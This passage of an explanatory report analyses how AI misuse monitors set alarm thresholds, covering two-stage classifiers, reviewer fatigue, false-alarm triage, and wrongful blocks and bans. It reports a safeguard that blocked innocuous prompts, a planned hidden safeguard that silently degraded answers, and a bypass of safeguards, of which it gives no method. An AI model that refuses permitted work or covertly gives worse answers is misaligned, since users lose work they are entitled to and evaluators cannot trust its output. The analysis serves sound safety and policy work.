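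## Where should the threshold be set, and what should an alarm trigger?

An operator with calibrated scores still has to decide how likely harm must be before acting. That threshold depends on the downsides of acting on a false alarm and how much harm acting on a real one would prevent.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_F the cost of acting against a harmless case, and C_M the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting costs (1 − p)C_F on average, and not acting costs pC_M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

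p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the operator should act when the probability of a real problem is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The operator only needs to estimate this ratio, not the harm of each error separately.

The monitor in the million-conversation example falls short of the 1% limit, with only 0.9% of its alarms right. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, acting on every alarm gives a loss of 9,999 from false alarms and 990 from the ten misses, or 10,989 in total. Switching the monitor off would miss all 100 cases, for a smaller loss of 100 × 99 = 9,900.

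The rule applies to each case separately, so the average alarm can be right more often than the rule requires. In the bell-curve example, harmful conversations score 2 standard deviations above harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A conversation reaches a 1% probability of harm at a score of about 3.3, but about 2% of all alarms above that score are correct. Setting the threshold there gives a total cost of about 9,400, only 5% less than with no monitor. If the separation were 4 standard deviations, the best threshold would reduce the cost by 72% compared with no monitor.

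The simple formula also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If acting prevents only half, the operator should use half of C_M, and the limit rises from 1% to 2%.

### Different actions, different thresholds

A company can respond to an alarm in many ways, and each has its own costs. The figures in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if the account is harmless | Harm prevented if it is harmful | Worth doing above |
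| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep its records longer | $0.01 | $100 | 0.01% |
| Have a person review it | $10 | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Block one request | $10 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Ban it | $1,000 | $9,000 | 10% |
| Ban it and report the owner to the police | $20,000 | $20,000 | 50% |

Review has a lower threshold than blocking because it can lead to any of the stronger responses. Reading an account's conversations might also move its probability of misuse from 1% to 0.01% or 80%, and the company can then choose a response again.

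Each row compares a response with doing nothing. If the probability that the account is harmful is 55%, reporting the owner is better than doing nothing, but a ban alone is better still. Adding a report to the ban prevents another $11,000 of harm if the account is harmful and costs another $19,000 if it isn't, so the report is worth adding only when the probability is above 19/(19 + 11), or 63%.

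For an aggregate monitor, the cost of a mistake grows with the size of the cluster. Suppose a campaign would do $100,000 of harm and each wrongful ban costs $1,000. If banning one account would stop the campaign, the ban is worthwhile when the probability that the campaign is real exceeds about 1%. If stopping it means banning 40 accounts, that probability must exceed 40,000/140,000, or about 29%. Larger clusters need stronger evidence, unless the harm grows with them.

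### A cheap first stage and a careful second one

The cost rule explains why many monitors work in two stages. If the first stage only passes flagged cases to the second, its false alarms use only a little computing, so it can have a low threshold. In the earlier example, a second check raised precision from 0.9% to 45%, though it also cut recall from 90% to 81%. The second stage checks only the cases the first one flags, so if the first catches 95% of harmful cases, the whole system can't catch more than 95%.

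In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured a system at Anthropic that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier reads every exchange between a user and Claude and passes about 10% of the traffic to a classifier roughly three times as large for a decision. Refusing that 10% outright would ruin the product, but an alarm from the small classifier only triggers the second check. The researchers could therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of examples from their own earlier attack tests. Although it is smaller, the first classifier accounts for about 77% of the computation because it reads everything.

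The final version's first stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal activity. It flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) had reported that the previous system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

A flag rate of 0.05% includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate, but it does limit precision. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, at most a fifth of the flags can be right. Recall is harder to judge. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests the system catches.

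*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds on the probe's score. The language model takes more compute than the probe, so it checks only the cases that score between the thresholds. It therefore never checks a harmless case that scores above the upper one.

Cunningham and colleagues' system judges each exchange separately, so it would pass every click from a click farm. An aggregate monitor needs a first stage that can select a group even when each member looks harmless. Brown and colleagues' monitor selects clusters by adding up the highest scores in each, but a campaign whose scores stay low never reaches its judge.

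### What rare targets do to reviewers

When people do the final review, their recall depends on how many false alarms they read. Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment that resembled airport baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found an error rate of 7% when 50% of the images contained a target, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when about 1% did. Later eye-tracking work suggests that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Expert readers at a breast-cancer screening centre also made more than twice as many errors on the same images when cancers were rare as when they were common.

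Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the habit of pressing the "no" key, because people missed less when they could correct themselves, but other experiments found the effect even when people could make corrections. All of this work concerns images, and reading conversations may be different.

If reviewers of AI conversations behave the same way, raising a monitor's threshold can help them find more harm. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and its alarms are right 1% of the time. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful cases it flags, overall recall is 63%. With a higher threshold, the monitor might have a recall of 75% and be right half the time. If reviewers then miss only 7% of the harmful cases it flags, overall recall is about 70%.

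Planting known harmful cases in the queue may help reviewers miss fewer real ones. A team that reviews 50 cases a week, one of them harmful, could add five harmful cases and raise the share from 2% to 11%. The team could also use the planted cases to measure how many the reviewers miss. Telling people how likely a target is doesn't seem to stop them from missing more targets when targets are rare.

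Axelsson was already worried about a related problem, alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites Chancey and colleagues (2017) as finding that repeated false warnings reduce trust and make people less willing to respond. It also cites a study of security analysts by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), which has "99% false positives" in its title.

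AI companies do not seem to publish how many customer cases their staff review. The closest figure is from the company mentioned earlier, where about 50 transcripts a week reach a person, but that company was monitoring its own agents rather than customers.

### Sorting the review queue

To study what happens after an alarm, Yan and colleagues collected 510 alarms from three families of safety monitors for AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and test set. Of these, 239 were false, with the share ranging from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. The share of false alarms would probably be higher on real traffic, where harm is rarer than in these tests.

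Raising the threshold would not have helped, because true and false alarms had similar scores. Of the 27 alarms that looked safest by the monitors' own scores, 12 were false. A random selection of 27 would have included about 13 false alarms.

The method learns a better order from a few cases that people have confirmed are safe. For each combination, it had 40 safe recordings that the monitor had passed and a set of unlabelled alarms. A program can learn what the safe recordings have in common and then look for alarms that share it. But the monitor passed these recordings and flagged the false alarms, so the two groups differ. A naive program would learn to recognise what the monitor already accepts and repeat its mistakes.

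Yan and colleagues deal with this in several steps:

1. They adjust the numerical description of each safe case to move it towards the border between what the monitor passes and what it flags, so that it makes a fairer comparison with the alarms.
2. Training normally pushes every alarm away from the safe cases. They push less hard on alarms that might be false.
3. They train three versions of the program from different random starting points, take the middle position that each alarm receives, and train one final program to reproduce that order.
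4. They adjust the order using groups of similar safe cases and the relations between alarms.

With this order, about 23 of the first 27 alarms were false, as were 65 of the first 104, compared with 50 of the first 104 when alarms were ordered by the monitors' own scores. In a larger test, 638 of 4,054 alarms were false, and the first 5% of the queue contained 94 false alarms instead of 34.

That 5% was about 200 alarms, so more than half of the cases at the front of the queue were genuine. A company that dismissed these cases without reading them would discard real detections. Yan and colleagues do not suppress any alarms or change the monitor's decisions.

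Reading probable false alarms first makes sense if each one is keeping a customer locked out. If the aim is to stop harm, it makes more sense to read the probable genuine cases first, but the gain from doing so is less certain. Over the whole queue, a false alarm ranked ahead of a genuine one only 62% of the time, compared with 55% for the monitors' scores. Starting with probable false alarms might also make reviewers less vigilant, since they would see so few genuine cases early on.

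A simpler alternative is to ask another language model to judge each alarm again. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old open model, found 18 false alarms in its first 27. Yan and colleagues did not try a leading model, which might do better than their method. All the alarms concerned single agent runs. To sort alarms about clusters, a company would need clusters it had confirmed to be harmless.

### Wrongful restrictions and bans

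A low threshold can leave users with a weaker model, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to harvest the model's answers. When one flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

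Complaints began at once. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that customers could not get answers to harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described asking "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model, though the same question worked soon afterwards.

The flag rate averaged under 5% but varied widely across tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers. Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in one general index and refused about 35% in a test of long projects. Another tester reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On an ordinary set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the blocked ones and 56% when they counted as failures, so the classifiers must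 have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell how many more harmful requests it misses, if any.

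These classifiers judge requests rather than clusters. The system at Discord, a chat platform, is closer to an aggregate monitor because it flags images that resemble known harmful material. In July 2026 the company admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May and another 200 in one weekend, some of them for pictures of chessboards and other grids. Discord's explanation, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, was that a match should have paused uploads until a person had reviewed the image, but a bug banned the account instead and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user.

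Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so the bans affected about 0.004% of them. The matching may have been accurate enough for its intended purpose. Discord had chosen a threshold for triggering a short pause, but the bug made it trigger a ban, which is much more severe.

### A flagged account and a shooting

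Too weak a response to an alarm can be far worse. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a connection between the attack and ChatGPT. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company flagged the shooter's conversations but did not warn the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports that the shooter had already had an account banned.

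If the allegation is correct, the company already had the alarm but did not escalate it properly, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped. Banning the account also does little to prevent violence outside the service, since the danger doesn't depend on the account.

Setting the threshold for police reports requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged whose owners never hurt anyone, and one case can't show that. Suppose there were 999 for every attacker. By the cost rule, reporting all 1,000 is right if an attack is more than 999 times as harmful as a needless police visit. With eight people dead, many would say it is. But this assumes a report prevents the attack. If the police could stop only one attacker in ten, an attack would have to be more than 9,990 times as harmful as a needless visit. Officers reading 1,000 reports would also face the same problem as other reviewers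 of rare cases.

### How many false alarms are tolerable?

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable. It defends this by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Weighing the harm of missing a harmful request against the harm of blocking a harmless one supports the decision, if one accepts that misuse could be that harmful. Suppose helping with a biological weapon is a million times as bad as giving a student a weaker answer. The company should then block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, the average biology request exceeds that threshold, and the company should block the whole subject except for requests it can show to be much safer than average.

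The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure how much harm a catastrophe would do, and a large enough guess justifies blocking anything. False alarms can also do much more harm than annoying people. Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI, so a block that delays a new drug could lead to deaths too.

How much harm a block prevents also matters. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, so blocking this behaviour in Fable prevented little harm. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block it, which caused more false alarms in routine coding. But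 the export controls had led the company to suspend the model for everyone for more than two weeks. When a single miss can lead to a suspension like that, a company will count the suspension as part of C_M, even if the miss itself was nearly harmless.

Critics of mass suspicion also argue that false alarms make the true ones harder to find. This objection applies mainly when people have to read the alarms, since an automatic response, such as switching to another model, takes none of a reviewer's time. Tolerating many false alarms is therefore easiest to justify when the response is automatic, mild and easy to reverse. It is much harder to justify for bans and police reports, which do more damage when they are wrong.

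Mild responses may not work against a campaign, however. For example, switching an account to a weaker model makes it harder to design a virus but doesn't slow down automated clicking on advertisements. For many of the harms that aggregate monitors are meant to detect, the effective responses are to block the accounts or investigate them, and both require better precision.

### Notice and appeals

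Users can't correct a false alarm they don't know about. When Anthropic launched Fable, it intended to keep one safeguard hidden. If a request seemed aimed at building advanced language models, Fable would give a worse answer without saying so. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Anthropic gave way the next day and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions altogether.

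Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them effective would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved. But nobody complains when a hidden safeguard is wrong, so its operator loses one of the few sources of information about its errors.

A notice to the user is also more useful if it gives a reason. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can set one off with text that someone else wrote. Users can report a wrong block, but in the categories where Anthropic considers its false positive rates lowest, including biology, it still charges for requests that it blocks before any answer appears.

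Successful appeals could supply the confirmed false alarms that Yan and colleagues had to work without, since all their safe examples came from cases the monitor had passed. Appeals are still a biased sample, and they don't reveal harm the monitor missed. For an aggregate monitor, each successful appeal is also evidence about the rest of the cluster. If one of 40 banned students proves that the conversations were homework, the company should reopen the other 39 cases without waiting for those students to appeal.

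Reopening a case requires the original conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and to find false positives, then deletes almost all of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for that long. A shorter period would ease such worries but leave less evidence for finding slow campaigns and for clearing people whom the monitor wrongly linked to one.
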